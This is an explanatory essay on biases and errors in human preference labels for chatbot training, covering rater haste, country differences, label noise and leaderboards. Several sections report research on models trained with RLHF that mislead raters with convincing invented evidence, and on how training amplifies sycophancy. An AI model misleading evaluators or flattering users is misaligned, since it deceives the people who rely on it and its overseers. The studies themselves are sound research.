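*compar:IA* describes a prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the choice more than the rest. Randomizing the answers' positions doesn't help, because every answer has an opening wherever it appears on the screen. A time limit could well strengthen prefix bias, because a rater who stops early has read only the openings. The time limit's effect on order bias is harder to predict. A rater who runs out of time has probably read the first answer more closely, which could make it more convincing or reveal its mistakes.

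### Does hurry make raters superficial?

Working conditions could contribute to most of these biases, because raters who are short of time may judge by what they can see quickly, such as length, layout and tone. If so, their mistakes would favor the same answers and, like labels copied from a chatbot, do more damage than random clicking.

The best-known evidence on people who judge under a time limit comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Thirty-five experienced readers, hired through Upwork, had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

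Raters judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF training, without knowing which version had produced them. The trained models were barely more accurate, but raters approved their answers more often. When both versions were wrong, approval of the wrong output rose from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. For reading questions, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another that the researchers had trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The trained model's wrong answers often had more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments.

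The judges didn't put less effort into the trained model's work. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. But at 250 words a minute, three minutes was only enough to read about a fifth of a passage, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words.

The study doesn't show that time pressure caused the mistakes. The time limits were the same before and after training, so the comparison shows only the effect of changing the answers. Testing the effect of time pressure would require showing people the same answers with and without a time limit.

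A pilot study by Wen and colleagues supports part of the mechanism. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their later verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, but only at 0.49 with whether it was correct. The students relied on quick checks even though they had ten minutes and a bonus for accuracy. It is unknown whether they would have relied on them less if they had had an hour.

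The study's main result is also in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and encouraged the models to exploit flaws in the reward. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim, though they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter found his defense unconvincing.

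If the critics are right, the jump in approval is weak evidence about normal RLHF, which may not produce such misleading answers. The judges still approved many wrong answers, including answers from the untrained model. The researchers made the finding about simple tests in a pilot before they trained the programming model, so bugs in the training can't explain it.

The evidence that people take shortcuts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that hurry makes them take more. A client could test the effect of hurry by randomly giving some raters two minutes and others ten to compare pairs of answers in which the longer, more confident one contains a planted mistake. If raters chose the flawed answer 60% of the time with two minutes and 50% with ten, about 530 labels under each limit would be enough to detect the difference, with the same 5% risks as before. If hurry is the cause, the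 difference should also be greater for long answers than for short ones.

### The strain hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that sustained strain from the work shifts many raters' preferences in the same direction. A rater who has spent weeks reading about abuse and suicide might start to favor answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and delay practical advice. The distressing material could come from the preference task or from content moderation the rater also does for the same vendor.

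They describe the effect on the labels with a short formula:

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the share of labels an answer would get from unaffected raters, f is the fraction of labels produced under strain, and δ is how much strain shifts those labels. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters and strain shifts them by 15 percentage points, an answer that would have got 50% gets 53%. This 3-point shift is small, but it recurs on every pair of that kind, and hiring more raters doesn't reduce it. Shared conditions may also make raters' labels correlated, which leaves the average shift unchanged but makes it harder to measure.

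The paper makes five predictions:

1. Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows as they spend longer with distressing content.
2. Models trained on such labels show the emotional style most strongly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral factual questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and give similar answers to neutral ones.
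4. With distressed users, affected models spend much more of their replies on validation than on steering the user toward advice or help.
5. On borderline prompts, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, affected models offer emotional support where other models would give a formulaic refusal.

The hypothesis is an untested proposal, and the numbers in its examples are illustrative. Most of the evidence that labeling work causes psychological strain comes from content moderation, and it doesn't show that strain changes how raters choose between two chatbot answers.

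Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and checking it requires records that AI companies and vendors don't publish. The other four concern finished models, which can sound warm for other reasons, such as a company's decision to train a warm chatbot. The paper's pilot study would compare three versions of an open model, but only to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work.

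The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Strain might make some raters want warmth and leave others numb or impatient, so that they prefer short, practical answers. If the two reactions were equally common, they would partly cancel out and look like ordinary disagreement between raters.

A company with access to rater records could check whether each person's labels changed over time, after adjusting for changes in topics, guidelines and models, any of which could produce the same drift. Stable labels after these adjustments would count against the hypothesis. A stronger test would randomly assign raters from the same vendor to distressing or neutral work and then have both groups judge the same pairs. This test would need ethical review because it would deliberately expose people to material that might harm them.

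### When users like what raters like

Some of these biases may simply be preferences. Many people find a bulleted list easier to use, and a good chatbot should be one that people enjoy using. *compar:IA* attributes many of voters' stylistic leanings to ordinary human judgment instead of labeling mistakes. It also notes that some voters may not read both answers carefully, so a vote for the longer answer isn't always a considered preference for detail.

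The objection is a good one when the answers differ only in style. If two replies about sourdough contain the same correct advice and most users prefer the longer one, a label that favors it is accurate. A client that changed the label would be replacing users' taste with its own. Studies that try to remove length bias can respect this. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, aims to keep extra words alone from making a wrong answer beat a correct one, not to make the models neutral about length.

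The objection is weaker when style hides a mistake. The workers who missed errors in assertive text were asked to find errors, not to choose a style they liked. The readers in the time-limit study earned twice as much for a correct verdict and still approved many wrong answers. A patient may like a long, reassuring reply about a symptom, but presumably not because it leaves out a warning.

Agreement with the user is a harder case. Some people who describe a quarrel with a friend want support even if they were in the wrong, and they may know they are getting it. A label that favors the supportive answer then correctly records what they want. The developer still has to decide whether a chatbot should give it to them, however accurate the labels are.

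For factual mistakes, a client can find out which kind of preference it has. It could show the two sourdough answers to two groups of users, telling one group that the advice to add salt is wrong and giving the other a note about something trivial in the same answer. Both groups need a note because any note draws attention to the answer it describes. If 60% of the group with the trivial note choose the long answer and 40% of the group told about the mistake do, a third of the answer's support came from people who didn't know about the mistake or didn't realize that it mattered.

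## Where raters live and which language they work in

Raters on one project may all share a preference that raters in another country don't have. Suppose a client shows the two sourdough answers to raters in Kenya and the United States. In Kenya, 62% choose answer B, which opens with sympathy and includes the bad advice about salt, compared with 50% in the United States. A gap like this has at least four possible causes, so it doesn't by itself show that Kenyans like warmer chatbots.

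### Four explanations for one gap

The Kenyan raters may value sympathy more than the American raters do. They may also take "helpful" to include kindness, while the Americans take it to mean practical. Some raters may miss the mistake about salt because they are reading in their second or third language. Pay may also matter. If the Kenyan vendor pays per task and the American vendor pays by the hour, the Kenyans have more reason to judge by the opening line.

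The right response to differences between groups of raters depends on the cause. A client might build different chatbots for people with different values, but it should rewrite the instructions if raters misread the criterion, translate the answers if they struggled with the language, and change the contract if they were rushed.

Before comparing countries, a client needs to know that its question measures the same thing in each one. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance, and it holds if people with the same opinion give the same answer whatever group they belong to. Suppose raters in Portugal and Norway are equally worried by a chatbot's reply about mixing medicines, but the Portuguese label a reply unsafe when in doubt and the Norwegians do so only when they are sure. Portugal will then produce more "unsafe" labels. If the Portuguese also flag more replies about baking and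 bicycle repair, they probably have a lower threshold for calling a reply unsafe. If the difference appears only for medicines, they may see medicines as riskier.

Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids the threshold problem, because everyone has to pick one, but it doesn't help if raters understand "helpful" differently.

### Judgments of safety and offense

Much of the research on raters' countries concerns harmful language rather than preferences between answers. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States to rate the safety of 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The paper concentrates on a second set of 350 conversations, which only Americans rated, and doesn't report how much the Indian and American ratings differed.

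For each of the dataset's 990 conversations, raters answered 24 safety questions, and a single yes makes a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This rule can turn small differences between countries into large ones. If raters in one country wrongly say yes to 1% of the questions and raters in another to 2%, and these mistakes are independent, the first group will call 21% of harmless conversations unsafe and the second group 38%.

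Quality control can also remove real differences between raters. Aroyo and colleagues dropped raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. A rater who sincerely thinks almost nothing a chatbot writes is unsafe would give much the same labels as one who isn't reading. The researchers acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from error needs more work.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) covered far more countries in *D3CODE*. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, how offensive they found English social media comments. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale. All participants reported good English, passed five control questions and earned more than the usual local rate for such work.

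Two people from the same region agreed only slightly more than two people from different regions. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 within regions and 0.09 to 0.11 across them. The largest relative difference was in sub-Saharan Africa (0.14 within the region and 0.10 with others), and there was none in the East Asian group. All these figures are low partly because, for half the sample, the researchers chose comments on which earlier raters had disagreed.

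Davani and colleagues also grouped people by their answers to a moral questionnaire that other researchers had validated across cultures. Agreement within these groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, extending both above and below the range for regions. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), which modeled safety ratings by demographic group, found large differences among raters of Asian descent. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

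The D3CODE paper also lists comments that most raters labeled offensive in half of the regions but not in the other half. These examples are weaker evidence of regional differences than they seem, because some comments had only three raters per region. Even if exactly half the people in every region found a comment offensive, the majorities in eight regions would split four to four 27% of the time by chance.

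Fluency is hard to judge from what raters report. Participants could choose "I do not understand this message", and those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so about 6% of the time, against 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. It seems unlikely that Americans and Australians understood English social media less well. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, or better able to notice that they had missed a reference. A client that used this option to measure fluency could rank its raters in the wrong order.

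Studies of hate speech found clearer national differences. In *Multi3Hate* (2024), Chinese raters called about 63% of items hate speech and American raters 51%. But raters from the same country also disagreed often. The published Krippendorff's alphas imply that two Americans labeled about 27% of items differently, and two Chinese raters about 26%.

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), raters from pairs of closely related countries agreed more than randomly formed groups of raters did, and raters from pairs of culturally distant countries agreed significantly less. Raters in Singapore tended to differ most from the others. The study used Prolific, Mechanical Turk and Tictag, so part of the difference could come from the platform if some countries' raters came mostly from one of them.

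### Preferences between chatbot answers

The PRISM dataset, the source of the repeated scores discussed earlier, is closer to preference labeling. Kirk and colleagues recruited English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose their own subjects and scored answers from some of 21 models. They all earned £9 an hour.

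The models' ranking varied with where participants were from. Compared with their overall ranks, one Llama model fell seven places in Asia, a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. These were the largest moves among many models and groups, so some are probably due to chance. Even random samples of 100 participants left the top ten models hard to separate. Participants in different regions also asked different questions. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region, and a model that handles abortion badly would rank lower in the United States even if everyone had the same preferences.

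Even within one country, no model was the favorite of most people. In the American sample, participants saw opening answers from up to four models, and the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, used the same questions in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country to match the national population. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips, and chose among four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama model. On most prompts, the other three varied along one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from a concern with security to a concern with self-expression.

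People within every country differed widely on both scales, but the scales didn't explain differences between countries. The researchers suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday matters. The World Values Survey asks about subjects such as God and abortion, while someone who wants a packing list may not care whether the answer has a religious tone.

This result leaves out a large difference between countries. The main analysis excluded every choice of the default Llama answer, which people chose 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Indian participants may like the default style less. Half of them also read the answers in Hindi, translated from English, which may have made the default answer seem less natural.

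Inattention could also explain some of the gap, since someone picking at random among four answers chooses the default 25% of the time. But it probably doesn't explain all of it. If every American paid attention and careful Indians had the same taste as Americans, Indians would have had to pick at random 72% of the time to choose the default 35% of the time.

By a rough calculation, country accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether someone chose the default. The rest comes from the person, the prompt and chance. But a model trained on the average choice in the United States would learn a different preference from one trained on the average choice in India, the other extreme, because the default won most American choices but only a minority of Indian ones.

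| Study | Who judged | Difference between countries or regions | Variation within them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, Aroyo and colleagues | 173 people in India and the US | Not reported | Not reported by country |
| D3CODE, Davani and colleagues | 4,309 people in 21 countries | Agreement across regions of 0.09 to 0.11 | Agreement within regions of 0.09 to 0.14 |
| *Multi3Hate* | Raters from five cultures | 63% called hate speech in China, 51% in the US | Two raters from the same country differ on about 27% of items (US) or 26% (China) |
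| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Some models move up to seven places out of 21 | Most popular model wins 45% of the time in the US |
| YouGov survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues | 15,000 people in five countries | Default answer chosen 35% to 61% of the time | Wide spread on both value scales in every country |

A study can also miss differences between raters if the answers it offers them are too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model writes four answers separately, 60% to 80% of the time none of the four expresses traditional or security-minded values. Raters can't show that they prefer a religious answer to a question about grief, for instance, if all four answers are secular. Traditional and security-minded values appeared more often when they asked a model to write four answers with diverse values at once.

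### Did African raters teach chatbots to "delve"?

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more than most people do. One popular explanation is that the habit came from raters in Africa. The Guardian's TechScape newsletter helped to spread it in April 2024 with a piece on how outsourced African labor shapes AI English. The explanation has four premises:

1. Many of the people who rated answers for the chatbots in question lived in English-speaking African countries.
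2. People in those countries use "delve" more than English speakers elsewhere.
3. As raters, they preferred answers that contained it.
4. Training turned their preference into a habit of the model.

Juzek and Ward, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, cite work showing that AI companies often recruit in the Global South. This work includes a 2023 Time investigation into Kenyan workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic, but filtering toxic text is a different job from choosing between answers. The raters for Anthropic's early Claude research and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 were in the United States. Companies rarely publish where their raters live.

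According to Juzek and Ward, follow-up research hasn't yet confirmed the premise that the overused words are more common in these raters' dialects.

In their own experiment on raters' preferences, Juzek and Ward first gave two versions of a small Llama model, from before and after preference training, half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts to continue. The later version used "underscore" about 125 times per million words, up from 4 in the earlier version, and "nuanced" 51 times, up from fewer than one. The researchers then gave each word a score based on its percentage increase in use and built 30 pairs of abstracts, similar in length and content, in which one abstract had a much higher total score.

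The study recruited 400 participants, most of them in Africa, and excluded 187 for failing attention checks, answering too fast or finishing too few items. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of the words the trained model uses especially often 52.4% of the time.

The statistical support for this preference is weaker than the paper claims. The main test treats 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made about 19 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but its reported significance test compares 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. That analysis implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true share could plausibly be between 49.3% and 55.5%. This range includes 50%, so the raters may have had no preference.

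The word "nuanced" also strongly affected the result. One use of it added 8.3 points to an abstract's score, more than the average difference of 5.5 points between the two abstracts in a pair. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% of the time when it did not.

Even a clear preference would be weak evidence about "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every abstract that contained it or one of 20 other well-known AI words. They removed them because many people now dislike these words. The experiment also had no participants from the Global North, so it can't show that Africans like this vocabulary more than Americans do. Juzek and Ward suggest other reasons raters might like it. Raters tend to be young, and most of this vocabulary was already becoming more common. Raters who skim unfamiliar text may also take formal words as a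 sign of quality.

Training could plausibly turn a slight preference for a word into much more frequent use. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 in the reward model's score, and training can reward the word every time it fits. The increase after training is consistent with this. But the two versions of Llama also differ in other training, and Juzek and Ward don't know who rated answers for Llama or where those raters lived.

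The claim is therefore unproven. A direct test would be to give raters in Nairobi, Lagos, London and Chicago the same pairs of answers, with the two answers in each pair identical except that one uses "delve" and the other "explore". If raters in all four cities chose "delve" equally often, location wouldn't explain the habit.

### Country and management in commercial data

AI companies have far more labels from different countries than academic researchers do, but they can't easily use them to find out what causes differences between countries. A company may use one vendor in India and another in the United States, with different pay, hours, time limits and kinds of task. If every Indian rater works under one set of conditions and every American rater under another, the company can measure only the combined effect of country and working conditions. Collecting more labels from the same two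 sites makes that measurement more precise but doesn't separate the two effects.

Differences in how rating sites are managed can easily look like cultural differences. Suppose that 70% of careful raters in each of two countries prefer answer A. If raters at the first country's site read every item, 70% of their labels favor A. If rushed raters at the second country's site read only 60% of items and pick at random on the rest, 62% of their labels do. The client might wrongly conclude that the second country likes A less. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) reports significant differences in safety judgments between annotation platforms as well as between regions.

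Even Community Alignment, a carefully documented public dataset, has this problem. After their survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues used a commercial vendor to collect its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. The vendor paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. It trained them in groups of 500, each group sharing one country and language, and a group could start the main work only after passing 85% of its attention tests. A lenient trainer or a confusing first week could therefore affect only one country's labels.

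Language is also tied to country in this dataset. Most raters outside the United States judged answers in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, but all raters had to read instructions and write explanations in English so that managers could check their work. The vendor screened raters for some knowledge of English, and the researchers warn that the labels may not represent people who speak none. They also struggled to recruit less educated raters, possibly because of the English requirement. A difference between French and American labels could therefore be a difference between French people who are comfortable working in English and Americans in general.

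### A study that could separate the causes

To separate these causes, a client would have to give raters at several sites the same items, pay and instructions, then change one condition at a time for a random half of each site's raters.

| Possible cause | What to vary at random within each site | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions | Time limit and form of pay | The gap between countries shrinks when everyone has ample time and hourly pay |
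| Fluency | Language of the answers, for bilingual raters | The gap shrinks when raters read in their stronger language |
| Reading of the criterion | Whether raters see a definition with examples | The gap shrinks when everyone has the definition |
| Values | Nothing, since nobody can assign values | A gap remains after the other changes |

The definition has to be neutral. If the client tells raters to ignore sympathy, the gap may vanish even though the raters' values still differ. A definition such as "choose the answer you would rather receive" makes the question clearer without favoring either answer. Davani and colleagues included a version of this test in D3CODE by giving only half of their participants a definition of "extremely offensive".

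Equal pay is also hard to arrange across countries. PRISM paid everyone £9 an hour, but £9 is worth more in some countries than in others and may attract graduates in one place and students in another. The client could pay half the raters at each site the same dollar amount and the other half the same multiple of the local median wage. If the gap between countries is similar under both schemes, pay is unlikely to explain it.

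Comparing raters across countries requires at least two sites in each country, preferably run by different vendors. If a client has one site in Kenya and one in the United States, a difference in their labels could come from the countries or from the two managers. If two Kenyan sites resemble each other more than either resembles the American sites, country becomes a better explanation, though two sites are still few.

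The number of raters matters as well as the number of labels. As in the test of hurry, detecting a difference between 60% and 50% takes about 530 independent labels per site. But one person's labels tend to resemble each other. If each rater gives 20 labels with a correlation of 0.1, the client needs about 1,540 labels from 77 raters per site. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* recommends having more raters judge each item, even if each rater judges fewer items, and analyzing the results with a model that allows for differences among raters and among items.

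Gold questions and duplicates at every site would show whether raters' attention differed despite the equal conditions. They need to be translated as carefully as the main items, because an answer that is obvious in English may not be obvious in a poor translation. No published study seems to have done all of this with preference labels.

### Averaging, weighting or keeping groups apart

The simplest way to use labels from several countries is to pool them. Since people within a country disagree so much, separate chatbots for India and France would still give many Indians and French people answers they don't like. Smaller groups also produce noisier results, as PRISM's samples of 100 people did. On a factual question, such as whether salt slows yeast, a client has no reason to want a different answer in each country.

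Pooling labels from different countries weights each country by its share of the labels, which depends on where the vendor recruits raters. Suppose 70% of labels come from the United States, where 80% of raters prefer direct answers, and 30% come from India, where 40% do. Direct answers then get 68% of the pooled labels. If 70% of users are Indian and 30% are American, and the raters are typical of their countries, only 52% of users prefer direct answers.

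Weighting corrects this by counting each Indian label more and each American label less. This makes the result less precise because it depends heavily on a few labels. In these proportions, 1,000 weighted labels provide about as much information as 570 equally weighted ones. Weighting also assumes that the labels mean the same thing in both countries. If Indian raters misread "direct" as "rude", weighting would give their misreading more influence.

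An average can hide worse results for some groups, even when it is well weighted. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of 100 Americans choose one model for everyone. An all-White group tended to choose models that scored better across the whole population than a representative group's choices did, so a client who looked only at the overall average would prefer the all-White group. But among people who weren't White, its choices tended to score worse than the representative group's.

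Keeping the groups separate makes such losses visible and allows a chatbot to adapt its manner to the user. But if a site rushed its raters and the client trains a local model on their labels, that difference in management can become a lasting difference in the product. Separating the groups may also encourage stereotypes, since a Brazilian user would get what the average Brazilian rater liked. Davani and colleagues warn against treating any culture's labels as more correct than another's, and argue that a different moderation policy isn't justified just because a group tends to find more content offensive.

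A client can choose between these options after collecting the labels if it records each rater's country, language, vendor, pay and time limit. If it keeps only the average, it can't separate the labels later. For tone and other matters of taste, separate training makes sense once a difference between countries persists when raters work under equal conditions with clear instructions. Until then, pooled or weighted labels are safer for training, and the client can use separate results for each country to decide where to investigate.

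## What label errors do to reward models and model rankings

A client's combined labels will include some from raters who clicked without reading and some from raters who share a bias. Random answers from the first group shrink the differences between a reward model's scores. The second group's bias becomes part of the scores, and training then pushes the language model toward that bias.

### Random answers shrink the gap

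Suppose 80% of careful raters would choose answer A over answer B. If the raters' attention rate η is 0.7, A still wins, with 71% of the labels (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71). In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A's lead falls from ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.71 / 0.29) = 0.90.

Label errors shrink the reward gap most in clear-cut pairs. The gap falls by half, from 2.94 to 1.48, when 95% of careful raters agree, but by less than a third, from 0.41 to 0.28, when 60% agree. The better answer still scores higher in each pair, but a dangerous answer now scores closer to a merely clumsy one.

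Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested reward models on Anthropic's early data by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on some of the 160,800 training pairs. Swapping 15% of labels at random is equivalent to replacing 30% with coin tosses (η = 0.7), because half of the tosses give the right label by luck. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers halved at about 16% swaps in a model with 86 million parameters, and at about 33% in one with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the chosen answer scores higher, barely changed, falling 0.9 points at 10% swaps. A client that monitors only accuracy would hardly notice the problem, because accuracy ignores the size of the gap.

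Wu's results suggest that label errors don't shrink every score gap by the same factor, so the client couldn't fully compensate by training the language model harder on the scores. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Length may be easy to learn even from bad labels, while recognizing a sound argument takes more clean examples.

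Wu also swapped only the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu takes this as a warning, since people are least sure about close pairs. But a rater who guesses on close pairs still gets about half of them right, whereas Wu reversed every one, which is more like bias than carelessness.

### A shared bias enters the score

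Suppose two answers are equally good, one is longer, and 62% of careful raters prefer the longer one. The reward model learns to give the longer answer a bonus of ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bonus. Inattention reduces the bonus to 0.34 at η = 0.7, but it also reduces the reward for accuracy by about the same proportion.

The language model then learns to write answers that score well. In the idealized version of this step, which penalizes the model for drifting from where it started, an answer's share of the output after training is proportional to

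(its share before training) × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the client optimizes. If the model starts out writing the long version half the time, it writes it 62% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 4 and 99% at β = 10. A mild preference among raters has become something the model does almost every time.

A trait can spread without raters liking it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built models whose better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant word. An AI judge chose the better answers for their quality, and people in a follow-up survey chose similarly. The labels recorded which answer was chosen but not why, and training raised the share of answers containing the word from about 19% to nearly 100%. The researchers created the link between the word and quality deliberately and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

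### Why flattery grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a chatbot more sycophantic. They considered a user with a false belief and divided the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Very weak optimization makes agreement more common if the agreeing answers have a higher average score than the corrections. If the reward model fits the labels, this depends on the log odds that raters prefer agreement, averaged over all pairs of one agreeing answer and one correction.

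Agreement can fall even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most of these pairs. Suppose a model corrects the user half the time and otherwise gives one of ten agreeing answers, each equally often. Each of the first nine is preferred to the correction by 57% of raters, but the tenth, which endorses something absurd, is preferred by only 2%. The log odds are 0.28 for each of the nine and −3.89 for the tenth, so the average is −0.14. At β = 0.1, agreement therefore falls from 50% to 49.8%.

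Stronger optimization reverses the result. Agreement rises to 54% at β = 1 and 74% at β = 4, because training has removed the absurd answer and kept the nine plausible ones. A client that tests early in training could therefore wrongly conclude that its labels discourage sycophancy.

The increase also depends on how common the habit is before training. With a bonus of 0.49 and β = 4, a habit such as endorsing false beliefs gains 38 percentage points if it starts at 50%, but fewer than six if it starts at 1%.

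Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give agreeing answers higher scores than corrections. For each of many prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

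This is good evidence for the optimization half of the argument but weaker evidence about raters, because the experiment started from finished reward models and didn't trace their scores back to individual labels. Most prompts also favored correction, so the same training can make a chatbot more honest on one question and less honest on another.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief. Nobody has tested this directly. A client could do so by having half its raters write questions and judge the answers, while the other half judge answers to those same questions.

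### How much random error training tolerates

The best-known early measurements are in Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They trained a language model with 770 million parameters to summarize posts and hold conversations. They treated a larger reward model's labels as correct and reversed a chosen share of them. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's.

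When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45%, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons. If careful raters always picked the better answer, this error rate would correspond to an attention rate of only 0.1. At 50%, training made the model slightly worse.

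Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label error, including one concentrated on close pairs, and found that the kind of error mattered little compared with the error rate. None of the three favored long, flattering or confident answers, so this finding doesn't extend to biases that raters share.

Newer work also finds that reward models tolerate considerable label error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones and tested the models trained on them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The score fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random labels and to 0.757 with 50%, while a model trained only on random labels scored 0.532, close to guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that a predicted relationship between model size and performance held even when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, though the fit was looser. The paper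 suggests that noisy labels may require more comparisons.

Other methods are more sensitive to label errors. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which many developers now use, trains the language model on the labeled pairs without a separate reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO's performance deteriorates quickly when the chance of a reversed label depends on the answers being compared. In control tasks such as simulated movement, *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) found that some methods lost up to 73% of their performance on particular datasets as the share of wrong labels rose from 0% to 20%.

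Some claims that models tolerate label errors also relied on bad data. Earlier studies reported that models could learn mathematics from reference answers that were all wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked one such dataset and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were correct. After they removed these answers, the trained model did 8% to 10% worse than one trained on clean data. They also corrected 372 of 600 human-written database queries and found that training on the originals lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. Both tests used answers that a program can check, so the percentages don't apply to preference labels.

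In preference data, labels that look wrong may reflect what raters sincerely prefer. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of Anthropic's early preference data is noisy. If much of that noise is sincere disagreement, this may help explain why training on such data still works.

The distinction between random and shared errors also appears in training with automatic checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of that research, concludes that systematic errors act much like noise as long as the language model can't exploit them for a higher reward. It can easily exploit a preference for length because it can already write longer responses.

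### What voters do to a leaderboard

Random votes rarely put the wrong model on top, but they increase the number of votes needed to settle a ranking. Suppose careful voters prefer model A to model B 55% of the time. Detecting this preference takes about 1,100 votes, with the same 5% risks as before. At η = 0.7, A's share falls to 53.5% and the test takes about 2,200 votes. The number of votes needed is proportional to 1/η², so η = 0.5 requires four times as many votes as η = 1.

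A bias that raters share can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A would win 55% of the votes without the bias, which is a lead of 0.20 in log-odds. If model B always writes the longer answer and raters' preference for length adds 0.49 to its score, B leads by 0.29 and A wins only 43% of the votes, however many people vote.

Random voting can also reverse a ranking if different models face different voters. Suppose A would beat a common rival 70% of the time and B would beat it 65% of the time. If A's voters have an attention rate of 0.5, so that half their votes are random, and B's voters read everything, A's share falls to 60% and B appears stronger. Assigning voters to models at random prevents this.

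Chatbot Arena, whose voters are unpaid, tries to correct for one kind of shared bias with a ranking adjusted for style. The adjustment adds a term to the usual formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × d)

Here d is the difference in length or formatting between the two answers, and b is the weight voters give that difference, estimated from all the votes. If A and B each write the longer answer some of the time, we can use the votes to estimate how much length affects voters' choices, and the adjusted scores can restore A's lead of 0.20.

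The adjustment works only for features that someone has thought to measure, and flattery and unjustified confidence are harder to measure than bullet points. The adjustment can also overcorrect, because a longer answer may win by including something useful, such as extra exceptions in a legal memo.

The main criticism in 2025 was about access to testing rather than style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model and retract scores they didn't like. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each got 3,000 votes against equally good rivals, the top scorer would win about 51.8% of its votes by luck alone. That advantage would fade with new votes after release. But if some versions please voters more than others, the company has selected for pleasing voters, and the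 advantage will last.

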